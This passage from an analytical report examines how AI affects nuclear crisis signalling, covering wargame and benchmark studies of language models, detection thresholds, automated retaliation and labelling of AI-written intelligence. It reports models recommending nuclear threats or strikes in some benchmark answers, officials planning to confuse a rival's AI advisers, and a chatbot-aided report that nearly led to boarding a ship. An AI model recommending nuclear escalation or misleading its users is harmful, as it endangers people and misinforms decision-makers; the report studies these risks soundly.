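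### Does a model give the same answer twice?

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI used a much simpler format and got very different results. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a short list of options. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

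In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the difference from Payne's games probably has a lot to do with the format. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, with no losing position and no approaching deadline. A government that tested a model in only one of these ways would get a misleading idea of how the model behaves.

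The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek's model to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

In one scenario, Meta's Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four of five runs and using force in the other. If those proportions held, two analysts who each asked once would get different advice about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Each might then report that single answer to a superior as the model's assessment. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it chose nuclear use most often.

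The country's name affected the models' recommendations more than alarming language did. Jensen and colleagues put different nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical scenarios. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding language about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

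Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. But a model with strong expectations about a country might also read an ambiguous convoy there as more threatening, as Jervis found people do. This is an inference, because the benchmark's questions were about what a state should do, not what its movements meant.

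The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. Its options also omit private signals and requests for more information, which a cautious government would often choose. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

### From playing a leader to summarising intelligence

A model that acts aggressively when playing a leader will not necessarily be alarmist when summarising intelligence, because playing a leader means choosing what a country will do, and summarising means describing what another country has done. The models playing leaders also had a goal that rewarded winning, and a model writing a summary has no such goal.

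The forecasts in Payne's game are the closest match to intelligence work, because each model had to infer an opponent's next move from its past behaviour. But the game gave the models a far cleaner record than any analyst has, listing exactly what the opponent had signalled and done in each of the last five turns and whether the two matched. All the errors were therefore errors of interpretation. A real pipeline would also introduce errors into the record itself, such as missed vehicles, mislabelled trucks and reports left out of the summary.

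Even this clean record kept dramatic escalation longer than restraint. To imitate human memory, Payne left an opponent's most dramatic escalations beyond its stated intentions in view after the five turns had passed, and they could influence a player for ten turns or more. An opponent that did much less than it had threatened had no such entry, so its restraint dropped out of the record after five turns. The designers of a real system that ranks or stores reports could easily make a similar choice without thinking of it as a judgement about the adversary.

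OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament, so the scores are of little use for predicting what their current models would do. The problems with deadlines, unstable answers and lopsided records are more useful for deciding what a new test should check.

None of these experiments had a language model interpret real signals from a past crisis. The closest is Katagiri and Min's work on Berlin, but their simpler statistical model only sorted documents and did not assess Khrushchev's intentions. Jensen and colleagues based their scenarios on historical crises but removed identifying details. A test on the original telegrams would be more realistic, but a language model's training data probably includes the outcome of the Berlin crisis, so the model might give the right answer without interpreting the signals correctly.

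## How does an opponent act when it knows a machine is reading it?

A government that wants to send a signal in a crisis now has to guess what the other side's software will detect. If it expects the software to filter out a small gesture, it can make a bigger one, repeat it through several channels or speak to the opposing leaders directly. It can also exploit gaps in what the software detects to hide what it is doing.

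CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games, held in early 2023, that offer some evidence on how officials might choose. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, ran a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how extensively the rival used AI. Each player then chose three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6.

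The average severity of responses did not differ significantly between players who knew about the rival's AI and those who didn't, but the mix of responses did. Informed players chose the mildest kind of response ten times, and uninformed players chose it four times. Level 3 responses made up 36 percent of the informed group's choices and 60 percent of the uninformed group's. According to CSIS, the informed players expected the rival's software to pick up weak signals, while the others probed the rival's capabilities and resolve. With so few players, this is only a hint. CSIS had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the games couldn't show whether the rival would have noticed the weak signals.

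### Louder signals

A stronger signal is more likely to pass a confidence threshold. A government that would once have sent a destroyer to show resolve might send a carrier group, in case the software ranks the destroyer too low for anyone to read about it. But the carrier group is harder to withdraw without embarrassment, and it looks more like preparation for war. In the last round of the CSIS games, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes, the uninformed players retaliated significantly harder than the informed ones, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

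The need to make signals large enough for software to register is a bigger problem when a state wants to show restraint. In the simplified version of Kydd's model, a reassuring gesture has to carry more risk than an untrustworthy state would accept, but no more than *T*, the most a trustworthy state would accept. When software reads the gesture, its risk must also be at least *N*, the risk of the smallest gesture that the software registers.

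When *N* is greater than *T*, no trustworthy state would risk a gesture large enough for the software to detect. Pulling back one brigade might have convinced a human observer, but the software misses it. The software would clearly detect the withdrawal of a whole division, but that would leave the border open.

A sender can also make a gesture harder to reverse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government's intentions can change, so a signal of its present aims may not reassure anyone about its future ones. They discuss how the United States could reassure rivals about very powerful AI, but the same problem applies to withdrawing missile launchers, which can return to the border overnight. Dismantling the launchers would be far more convincing, but it would leave the sender worse off if the opponent attacked anyway.

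### Repeating the message, or going round the software

Repeating a message through several channels helps if the channels are independent. When each of three channels has a 40 percent chance of getting the message through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent. If all three feed the same fusion software, that chance may be little better than 40 percent. Repetition also adds to the material that has to be sorted, and public statements were already too noisy to have much measurable effect on the White House during the Berlin crisis. A government that changes its ship movements, radio traffic and speeches on the same day may even appear to be mounting a coordinated surge.

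Speaking directly to leaders avoids much of this. Both groups in the CSIS games relied on diplomacy, and the uninformed group did so more because its players wanted to reduce their uncertainty about the rival's software. Trager's argument about private threats suggests that direct communication can work.

A leader who receives a private assurance will still want to check it, probably against intelligence that software has filtered. If a president truthfully says that the launchers have been withdrawn, but the other side's map still shows six of them near the border, the assurance will look like a lie, and the sender may be worse off than if it had said nothing.

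Players in both groups also sent more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, although they realised that the rival's software might misread the move. Some of the informed players thought the software would treat the extra surveillance as routine, because wars are rare and surveillance is common. That is plausible for a model that takes base rates into account, but anomaly detection software would be more likely to flag the increase.

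The remaining choice is to exploit the filter, by keeping real preparations below its thresholds or by making harmless activity look threatening. The informed players discussed ways to confuse the software that advised the rival's leaders, hoping to gain an advantage without provoking escalation. Deception can calm a crisis if it protects the missiles a country would need to retaliate, because the opponent has less to gain by striking first. Deception that hides an attack, or persuades the opponent that one is coming, makes a crisis more dangerous. Either way, an opponent that discovers the deception has reason to doubt its sensors the next time they show a withdrawal.

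### A rule for sending signals

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) model a sender who can plan its signals before a crisis begins. A challenger wants something that a defender holds, such as a strip of territory, but doesn't know whether the defender values it enough to fight for it. The defender takes a step of some cost, and the challenger sees this and decides whether to attack. If attacked, the defender fights or gives way.

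In the standard version of this game, the step must impose a large enough loss on the defender to discourage bluffing. If the territory is worth 10 to a defender who would not fight for it, and a convincing show of resolve deters 40 percent of challengers, then a convincing bluff is worth 4 on average. A resolved defender must therefore accept a loss of at least 4 to distinguish itself from a bluffer.

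Sawada and colleagues change one thing, which is that the defender commits to a rule before it learns how much it will value the territory. The rule fixes which step the defender will take in each case, and a law or an automated system could impose it. The defender can still give way if the challenger attacks, but it can no longer bluff, so the least burdensome step that the challenger can recognise is enough.

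The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a signal. Suppose the least damaging step means a loss of 1 for the defender, who has an 80 percent chance of turning out to be resolved. If only resolved defenders take the step, the expected loss is 0.8. If only unresolved defenders take it, the expected loss is 0.2, and the challenger learns just as much. The better rule is therefore for unresolved defenders to take the step and resolved defenders to do nothing. Sawada and colleagues find that this reversal lowers the expected loss whenever resolve is more likely than not.

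They compare their rule with hand-tying. When a leader can create a large enough penalty for backing down, hand-tying still serves the defender better than the rule, though it may lead to more wars. When only small penalties are possible, the rule serves the defender better and makes war less likely.

The challenger in this model has unlimited attention and sees both the rule and the step perfectly. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, assumed roughly the same of the Russians during the Cuban missile crisis, when he said they "would know immediately" if American forces reduced their alert. This assumption is a poor description of an intelligence pipeline, where the recognisable step that requires the least sacrifice is also the one a threshold is most likely to filter out. Sawada and colleagues leave two factors to later research: the effort of processing information and the chance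 that an adversary misreads one action as another.

Adding those errors would probably make the choice of rule more important. Under the ordinary rule, if the software misses a resolved defender's step, the challenger may attack a country that will fight back. Under the reversed rule, a miss makes an unresolved defender look resolved, which may protect it. The dangerous error under that rule is a false detection, which makes a resolved defender look weak and invites an attack.

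### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built their model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) around detection errors. They had cyberattacks in mind, where a victim often can't tell who attacked it or whether anyone did. In 1998, for example, American investigators initially blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

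The model has one defender and one or more possible attackers. The defender's warning system may raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or identify the wrong attacker. The defender wants to retaliate only against whoever is guilty. When there are several possible attackers, each may escape blame because the defender could suspect another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack, so the others face less risk of retaliation and attack more often too.

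In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each warning then deserves a firmer response. Detecting more attacks also always helps, provided that it doesn't become harder to tell who carried them out. But if the additional attacks are especially hard to attribute, detecting them can weaken deterrence, because they make the evidence about every possible attacker less clear. Sharper evidence can also weaken deterrence, even with a single attacker.

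Baliga and colleagues show this with an example in which an attacker gains one third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. The defender retaliates only if it thinks an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. At first the defender has only an ambiguous warning. Then it learns to recognise a clue, such as a snippet of code, that proves an attack took place but appears in only a quarter of attacks.

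| | Ambiguous warning only | With the new clue |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that leave proof | None | 1 in 4 |
| Attacks that produce only an ambiguous warning | 3 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of the same warning when there is no attack | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance of retaliation after an ambiguous warning | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that the attacker attacks | 25 percent | 33 percent |

The defender has strictly better information than before but suffers more attacks. Once it knows that some attacks leave proof, a warning without proof looks more like a false alarm. The defender responds to such warnings less often, and the attacker takes advantage of this.

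Military software could have a similar effect. A detector that identifies one type of launcher almost perfectly might lead a staff to dismiss vaguer signs of preparation that it used to take seriously. The opponent can exploit this only if it has some idea of what the detector can do. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is, and they note that a completely secret improvement could only help the defender. They think partial knowledge would produce the same effects as full knowledge.

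The model also assumes that the defender knows its own error rates and applies Bayes' rule to them. A leader who has never heard of the threshold behind a warning cannot do this. Finally, the potential attackers can only attack or refrain. They cannot make conciliatory gestures, so the results concern deterrence and not how well a government can recognise restraint.

### Does AI favour hiding or finding?

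Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that AI may help the hiding side more than its opponent. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) reason in *Military Deception* that a military knows its own forces thoroughly and can use that knowledge to plan disguises, while its opponent must rely on incomplete, noisy and possibly false data. They predicted "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically. Such a system could succeed by making the opponent's data too confusing to interpret, even if it didn't create a convincing false picture.

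Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in response to analysts such as Rose Gottemoeller, Paul Bracken and James Johnson. They worry that abundant sensors and AI will make mobile missiles and submarines much easier to find and destroy. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a largely admiring review, sets out Geist's two reasons for doubting this.

More data won't help much if some of it is unreliable. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and can't safely derive it from the same reports. A second problem comes from computer science. Many different situations on the ground could have produced the same sensor readings, and the work of sorting through them can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer may arrive too late to be useful, after the launchers have moved.

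Lin accepts the mathematics but qualifies the conclusion. The result about computation applies to the worst cases, and commanders may mostly face easier ones. An approximate answer can also take far less computing, and may be good enough if the assumptions behind it are sound. But Lin agrees with Geist that a country whose missiles became easier to find would respond with decoys and other countermeasures.

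How accurate an answer must be depends on its purpose. An attacker must find all 20 of an opponent's launchers to disarm it. Even with a 95 percent chance of finding each one, and independent errors, it would find them all only about 36 percent of the time. An analyst looking for signs of a stand-down would learn a lot from seeing 15 of the 20 back at their base, and a government that wants to show restraint has no reason to hide them. AI could therefore be useful for reading signals even if Geist is right that it won't make a disarming strike reliable.

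Deception would nevertheless make honest signals less believable. Geist and Blumenthal expect that even sincere efforts at transparency would have trouble convincing the other side, because neither side could rule out that the evidence had been staged with advanced technology. In the earlier example of the missile base, seeing launchers and crews back home raised the estimated chance of a real withdrawal to 89 percent. That estimate assumed that an opponent hiding its launchers would stage such a scene only 10 percent of the time. If better technology raised that figure to 50 percent, the same image would put the chance of a real withdrawal at only 61 percent.

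### Handing the threat to a machine

A government can also use automation as a signal. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer is an extreme way for a government to tie its own hands, like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the system defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. They worry that a state could use a similar system to protect a conquest.

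*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain that tested that idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike on NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch the strike automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

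The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. About 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 percent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of each group supported crossing it.

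The wording may have exaggerated the contrast by stating that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz tested both versions of the threat on 117 members of Parliament. The MPs were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, yet they estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in either case. They also saw no significantly greater risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate or thought backing down would be easier to justify.

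The results give some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more effective, but the public and the MPs differed on why. Participants in the experiments knew that the system was on because intelligence agencies had confirmed it. In a real crisis, those agencies would have to work this out from fragmentary evidence, partly using their own software, and an automated threat cannot deter a target that never detects it.

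An automated system that threatens effectively may make it harder to reassure the target. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will keep it safe. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy could undermine this belief if leaders can't easily call the system off. A hypothetical Russian system would also launch when early-warning software reported an attack. If that software mistook an exercise for a strike, the system would launch even if NATO had shown restraint.

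According to Geist in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, nuclear states seem less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their forces could survive a first strike. If AI makes missiles easier to hide, it may also reduce the temptation to automate their launch.

### When both sides filter

In a crisis between two powers with similar technology, each side sends signals and filters the other's, and neither knows which of its acts the other has seen.

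Suppose country A pulls back some launchers and waits for country B to do the same. B's software has a 60 percent chance of detecting the withdrawal, and A's software has a 60 percent chance of detecting any reply. Even if B answers every withdrawal it detects, A will detect a reply only 36 percent of the time.

If A initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that B was willing to reciprocate, B's silence should lower that estimate only to 39 percent under Bayes' rule. A leader who assumes that both sides see everything would conclude that B had refused. That conclusion would be closer to the truth if both systems noticed 90 percent of such gestures, because the estimate after silence should then be 16 percent.

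The misunderstanding can then grow. Suppose B did see the withdrawal and pulled back its own launchers, but A missed the reply. When A gives up on getting a response and sends its launchers forward again, it looks to B as if A accepted a concession and then went back on its own. Both governments have acted reasonably, but each now has evidence that the other can't be trusted.

Fighting would make the filters worse. Some of the CSIS players worried that attacking a rival's communications would cut its AI models off from new information, so they would give outdated advice. If a government did this, its later offer to stop fighting could go unnoticed.

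Players who didn't know how their rival used AI wanted each side to understand the other's capabilities, because they thought this would make the crisis more stable. If side A revealed what its software could detect, side B could make its gestures of restraint large enough for the software to pick up. But B could also use the information to hide preparations for an attack, and A would have to decide whether to reveal it before knowing B's intentions.

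## Can automated analysis make an opponent's signals clearer?

Governments misread each other badly before they had AI. US intelligence agencies were slow to believe Gorbachev, and KGB officers in London reported signs of a war they themselves did not expect. To decide whether to use the software, governments therefore need to compare its mistakes with those they would make without it.

### Looking where no one had time to look

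The best argument for automation is that it can cover more sites. Suppose an opponent that wants to calm a crisis sends its launchers back to one of 40 bases. Analysts have time to examine images of ten randomly chosen bases a day, and they recognise the stand-down 90 percent of the time if they look at the right base. Their chance of finding it that day is 22.5 percent. Now suppose a detector examines all 40 bases but recognises a stand-down only 60 percent of the time. If it passes its detections to the analysts, and they wrongly reject one real stand-down in ten, the chance of finding it rises to 54 percent.

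This works only if the detector has a label for a stand-down and doesn't produce more detections than the analysts can review. If it wrongly flagged half of the other 39 bases, the analysts could review only about half of its detections in a day. The chance would then drop to about 26 percent, hardly better than without the software.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 experts, lists image sorting and some verification support among the uses worth trying first. Mistakes in these uses are easier to manage than mistakes in advice to a president.

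Software could plausibly have prevented some past failures. In 1995, a program that compared radar tracks with launch notices might have found Norway's message about its research rocket in seconds. Better coverage would not have made Gorbachev's cuts more credible to US agencies, because they already knew about the cuts and distrusted them.

### A plan for AI in strategic warning

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) proposes a large American and British programme to improve warning. The report is a joint project of Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation that works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. It points out that human analysts are short of time, hold on to existing beliefs and sometimes don't know a relevant source exists.

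Despite their ambitions for AI, in April 2025 they found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and some of the experts they interviewed doubted that any ever would. They saw more promise in tracking the conditions that make conflict likely and in quickly working out what might follow a shock, especially in places that intelligence agencies usually neglect.

The plan has three phases. Governments would first collect consistent data on past conflicts, including what triggered them. They would then build a set of separate models. Analysts would compare the models' outputs and treat them as evidence, not as finished intelligence. In the last phase, a simulation would run thousands of times to show how a conflict might start.

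The planned simulation bears directly on restraint because it would include factors that stabilise a situation as well as those that make it dangerous. RYAN's catalogue of indicators left the stabilising factors out. But Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hardly anyone collects data on these factors in a form that could train a model. Most existing collections hold a few hundred samples at best, and the researchers want tens of thousands of events. Crises between nuclear powers are far too rare to supply that many, so most of the examples would have to be coups, riots and civil wars. A model trained on those may not help much to explain why a missile brigade returned to base. AI models have improved a great deal since the report appeared, but the shortage of nuclear crises to train them on remains.

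### Did AI foresee the invasion of Ukraine?

As evidence that AI can help, Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the American company Rhombus Power's "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Anshu Roy, the company's founder and chief executive, said in The National (2023) that its Guardian platform had helped his team warn of the invasion months ahead. Guardian picked out important locations with unusual activity, and the team then looked at details such as business transactions near Russian forces. The retired general Stanley McChrystal, who praises AI forecasting in the same article, advises the company.

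Neither man said how often Guardian had warned of an invasion that never came, so this success is hard to judge. Suppose 20 companies each forecast war on a given tense border one time in five, by chance. About four would have been forecasting war in Ukraine in late 2021, and each could truthfully say afterwards that it had predicted the invasion.

The previous spring offers a good test, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine in March and April 2021 and then announced a pullback, although much of the equipment stayed. A system that raised the same alarm in spring and autumn detected a build-up, which other governments could see too, while one that rated the spring build-up as less dangerous would have come closer to inferring intentions. Rhombus could settle the matter by publishing its dated forecasts for both periods.

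American and British intelligence also warned of the invasion beforehand, so the case does not show that AI detected something people would have missed. It may show a more modest benefit for governments without spy satellites. Roy described drawing on open sources, and such a government could buy a similar service and share the evidence more freely than it could share an intercept.

Conflict Forecast, an academic project created by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, sorts six million news articles from the past 40 years to find patterns that come before wars. According to The National, the project showed a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, and another in April 2023. One of its researchers suggested that the second surge might have signalled the mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group two months later. That is a generous reading, because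 Russia was at war in April 2023 and its media had many other reasons to discuss military activity.

The project also found that about 90 percent of conflicts begin within two years of the end of an earlier one in the same country. A rule that flagged every country with a recent war would catch those conflicts without any AI. A forecasting system needs to beat that rule, and doing so would be most useful for countries that have been at peace for years. Researchers in Mueller and Rauh's field call forecasting conflict in those countries the "hard problem", and it includes most confrontations between major powers.

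### What happened at the Pakistani bases?

The claim most relevant to crisis signals concerns India and Pakistan. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), James Johnson repeats "recent reports" that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis, making it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

If that is accurate, software did what its supporters hope for. But Johnson gives the claim one sentence and does not identify the tools, their users or the bases. He also does not say whether the tools relied on AI, whether anyone in New Delhi saw the results, or whether the results arrived in time to affect a decision. Johnson is mainly a critic of such systems, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate their benefits, but his repeating the claim does not confirm it.

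To know whether the tools' reassurance could be trusted, an analyst would need to know how often they had labelled real preparations "routine". A count of false alarms would not be enough, because a program that labelled all activity "routine" would be right on every day when Pakistan was preparing nothing. There may be almost no cases of real preparations to test the tools on.

The crisis was probably that of May 2025, which the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the most significant between India and Pakistan in several decades. It ended after diplomacy led mainly by the United States. False information, some of it AI-generated, spread on an unprecedented scale and still makes it hard to establish what happened. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026) describes a paper from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which warned that the conflict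 could have "easily spiralled" and that AI-generated disinformation had affected it. Programs that generated false content made the rest of the crisis harder to follow, even if another program made the bases easier to interpret.

People who knew the facts also disagreed about what they meant. Researchers at BASIC, a British security organisation, interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and military personnel from the two countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). They found two deeply divergent interpretations of the crisis from the start. A tool that correctly identified every truck at a base would not resolve that disagreement.

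### Who gets the time that software saves?

Supporters also argue that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft identification experiments, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, but software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders some of that time back. They would then be less likely to make a snap judgement and strike first because of a false warning.

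Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* raises the objection that checking an automated system's outputs could use up the time it saves. Suppose a government has 12 minutes between detecting a possible attack and the last moment to respond. If its staff need seven minutes to process the warning, the leader has five left to decide. Software that cuts the processing to two minutes gives the leader ten. But if officers then need four minutes to check the software's answer against the original sensor data, the leader has six, one more than without the software.

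The government might also decide sooner. SIPRI (2025) warns that decision-support systems could push leaders to react faster and so make more errors. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels work more slowly and with more restraint. In a standoff that lasts for days, a government does not have to act as soon as its software has finished. The benefit depends on leaders using the time saved to ask questions, as the experts in the Carnegie exercise did.

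Horowitz cites one experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid, and the result favours the sceptics. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than those without the aid, because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when fully valid indicators contradicted it.

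Everyone in the experiment had access to those indicators. But an intelligence staff with 40 bases to monitor and time to look at only ten would miss most of the evidence without the software. The result therefore counts most against using AI to monitor things that people can already watch themselves, such as a single base at the centre of a crisis.

Horowitz thinks that excessive trust in AI may be only an early stage. He says users often expect too much of a new technology, then too little, and only later learn what it can do. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. A leader who had lost faith in AI might similarly dismiss a correct report that the launchers had returned to base. That leader would probably find it harder to dismiss a warning of attack, since ignoring a real one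 could be disastrous, and so may mostly distrust reassuring reports.

### Seeing one's own acts from the other side

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, think AI can help leaders see how their own actions look to the other side. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help leaders work out an opponent's possible motives. They want it to complement human judgement, not replace it, because a machine cannot feel the fear or trust that influences leaders in a crisis.

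A model might have helped NATO planners before Able Archer by reading their exercise script as a suspicious Soviet officer would. It might have picked out the radio-silent airlift and the dummy warheads as alarming. A person could have done the same, but a model can do it for every exercise, and a person may hold back criticism of a general's plan to protect their career.

Using automated analysis to check how a government's own planned exercise might look to an opponent avoids many of the problems of reading the opponent's signals. The government has complete information about its own plans, so it doesn't need to detect them. It has weeks to consider the results, and a false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary phone call or a change in the exercise script. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) counts low stakes and time for human review among the marks of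 a lower-risk application. Lin also wants clear criteria for evaluating the results, which are missing here because a government may not learn for years how its exercise looked to the opponent.

Others would extend the idea to whole crises. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, suggests that AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to run out of control and where they can contain it. Keay argues that the greatest strategic disasters come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions.

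There is little evidence that current models can do this well. Payne found that the models in his nuclear games reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed, yet often forecast the opponents' next moves badly. Johnson worries that such tools could narrow the options leaders consider, because a vivid scenario of escalation stays in the mind. His concern about "synthetic foresight" applies more when a leader asks what the enemy will do next than when a planner asks for five ways an exercise could be misunderstood, since a list of possible misreadings is harder to mistake for a prediction.

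### Does stability depend more on missiles than on software?

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend mainly on second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. He uses "stability" to mean that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. The more confident a state is that its forces would survive, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed.

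This confidence matters when a state sets its warning threshold. Let *C* be the harm from launching on a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. If a state expects to lose its missiles on the ground, *M* might be a quarter of *C*, and launching would make sense once the probability of an attack reached 80 percent. If its submarines could retaliate days later, *M* might be only one ninety-ninth of *C*, and the probability would have to reach 99 percent. The state with secure submarines can tolerate a much worse warning system because it can wait to find out whether an attack is real.

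Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. He suggests states that feel more vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. If so, software could do the most harm in some of the places where clearer signals are most needed.

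Horowitz also argues that many pessimists assume militaries will be careless, but that militaries test important systems strictly and want to keep control of their weapons. This argument is more convincing for nuclear forces than for the ordinary command where an analyst's chatbot nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese ship. But he says the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effects.

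His argument also complicates the case for wider coverage, because sensors that confirm a withdrawal can also help an attacker find the launchers. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical, because even an attacker that tracked every launcher would have to pass the locations to its forces and strike in time. But stability depends on whether the other side's leaders share that view. If a rival announces that it watched all 20 of their launchers return to base, they may be glad that it saw the withdrawal but wonder whether it could also find all 20 in a war.

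## What would keep an opponent's signals readable?

Governments could keep an opponent's signals readable by changing the intelligence pipeline, changing how leaders respond to a warning, and making agreements with the opponent. Almost nobody has tested these remedies in a real crisis, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

### Marking what a machine wrote

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot had helped write the report. A label would have told them. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, already requires the agencies to tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive.

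Agencies may omit the label to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. The labelling rule also exempts unmodified, free public chatbots that an agency uses lawfully. That exemption probably would not cover the ship report, because the chatbot handled classified intercepts. But the directive applies only to intelligence agencies, and it is unclear from public accounts whether it covered an analyst at a special operations command.

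The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require labels on AI outputs used for lethal targeting. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes the requirement more broadly, as a mark, visible to every user, on all AI outputs. The narrower requirement might not cover a false warning that leads to a mobilisation, because such a warning is not targeting.

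For other intelligence, the bill in the U.S. Congress would only have the agencies' chief AI officer examine whether to mark AI-generated information and how to preserve that information as it moves through the system. It had not become law by early December 2026.

A label adds little work, but it becomes less useful as AI spreads. If software helps with 95 of every 100 reports, the label isn't a sign of anything unusual, and staff can't recheck them all. Marking each claim and linking it to its source would be more useful. In the ship case, those links could have shown that the chatbot had connected the cargo to a nuclear programme. Under ODNI's directive, agencies should keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. According to Federal News Network, a separate standard from December 2024 sets out how analysts must cite open-source data and AI-powered services.

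There is little evidence on whether labels change what readers do. The West Point cadets, unlike the public, relied more on an AI described as well tested. Trained readers may therefore benefit more from a label describing a system's track record than from one disclosing only that AI was involved.

### Carrying the score and base rate to the briefing

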